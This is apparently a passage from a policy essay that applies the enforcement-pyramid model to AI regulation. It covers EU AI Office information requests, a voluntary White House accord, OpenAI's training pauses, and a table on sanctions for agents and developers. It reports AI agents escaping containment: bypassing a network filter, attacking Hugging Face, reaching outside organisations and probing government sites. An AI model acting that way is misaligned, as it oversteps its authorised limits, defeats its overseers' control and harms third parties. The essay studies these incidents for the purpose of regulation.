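| Level, from the base up | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
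|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talk with developers and accept documents they volunteer | Yes |
| Information request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Yes, in August and November |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself | None |
| Fine | Take up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Market restriction | Restrict access to the model or have it withdrawn | None |

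The Act doesn't require the Commission to escalate in this order. Market restrictions belong at the top because a fine may be too small to deter a large developer. Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion would lose €2 billion by delaying a model until it can contain it properly. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, so a company that considered only money would release the model even if it were certain to pay the fine. Losing European customers for a year might cost it several times as much. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the higher limit is €15 million, which would be 30 percent of a year's sales for a company with a turnover of €50 million.

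So far the AI Office has stayed near the base of the enforcement pyramid. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls its approach before August "very cooperative". He dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The second group fits responsive regulation well, because the Office took a firmer step with companies that had ignored a milder one.

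The Office also escalated after the July attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents and that the Office sent formal requests after finding these insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the first actions are always information requests, but that investigations are also possible.

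An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) on 24 November, calls for the Commission to go further and use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Four months is too short a time to accuse the Office of passivity. The companies had answered its August questions, and its November questions concerned particular incidents rather than repeating them. But if the new answers are evasive and the Office merely sends a third letter, it will start to resemble the inspectors at Pike River.

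Detection may be a bigger weakness. Virkkunen said that companies report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help. The open letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The American aviation regulator had the same weakness when Boeing's employees did not tell it about the simulator test.

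The pyramid may also not cover the violations that caused the most alarm. The agents escaped while their developers were testing them, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could restrict a model's sale but might be unable to penalize an escape that happened before the sale. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the containment rules as soon as a developer gives a model tools that can reach other people's computers.

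### An accord with no top

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

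The accord contains no threat of harsher measures, unlike the self-regulation at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for a whole industry. If an auditor finds that a company has ignored its own controls, the company can carry on as before. Customers and investors might punish the company if the findings became public, but it can avoid that by keeping the report private.

The signatories do face threats from elsewhere. In September, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that the American consumer protection agency was investigating the industry, and Virkkunen said that several states were too. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. If companies now think new laws are likely, they have more reason to keep the accord's promises than when they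 signed it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI restricted itself several times in the summer of 2026. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. It then began a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

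On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A few days later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

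This looks like an enforcement pyramid in which OpenAI was both regulator and regulated. Its responses grew harsher as the problems continued, and idle computers and a lost release are more convincing than an apology. But OpenAI also decided when to ease those responses. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and less than a month later another agent escaped its restrictions. In September the company said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the party with the most to gain from resuming.

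Outsiders can't easily tell what set off the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked it to incidents in the summer. It is also unclear how voluntary the pauses were. The Commission's powers had just taken effect, but OpenAI might have paused anyway to protect its reputation.

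A regulator could reduce penalties for a developer that pauses work promptly after an incident, identifies the incident, and lets outside evaluators check the repair before it resumes. The American Audit Policy offers polluters a similar bargain. If the developer resumes without the check, the regulator should move up a step in the enforcement pyramid. This would also protect a careful developer from rivals that keep working while it pauses, provided the regulator makes them stop for the same faults.

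### Which elements transfer

The conditions in the table are stricter for agents, because so little is known about how they respond to sanctions over time.

| Element of the pyramid | For an AI agent | For its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient start | Only for actions that are cheap to reverse | Yes, if the regulator can detect violations quickly and the possible harm isn't grave |
| Warning | Only if the agent stores and uses it, or its operator acts on it | Yes, if it sets a deadline and names the next step |
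| Escalation | Yes, as containment, if it reaches every copy with the same fault | Yes, if the law covers testing as well as sale |
| Leniency for a good record | Only for the same version and similar tasks, with a record from ordinary work | Yes, if outsiders have verified the repairs |
| Severe sanction in reserve | Yes, as incapacitation, if someone can switch the agent off | Yes, if it costs more than the violation gains and the regulator is willing to use it |
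| Skipping rungs | Yes, by requiring human approval for grave or irreversible actions | Yes, if the regulator can stop the activity before it finishes investigating |
| Help from third parties | Yes, if they can trace the agent's actions to an operator | Yes, if the developer doesn't control what auditors and whistleblowers can report |
| Self-restraint | Not as a substitute for outside limits | Yes, if someone else checks the repair before work resumes |
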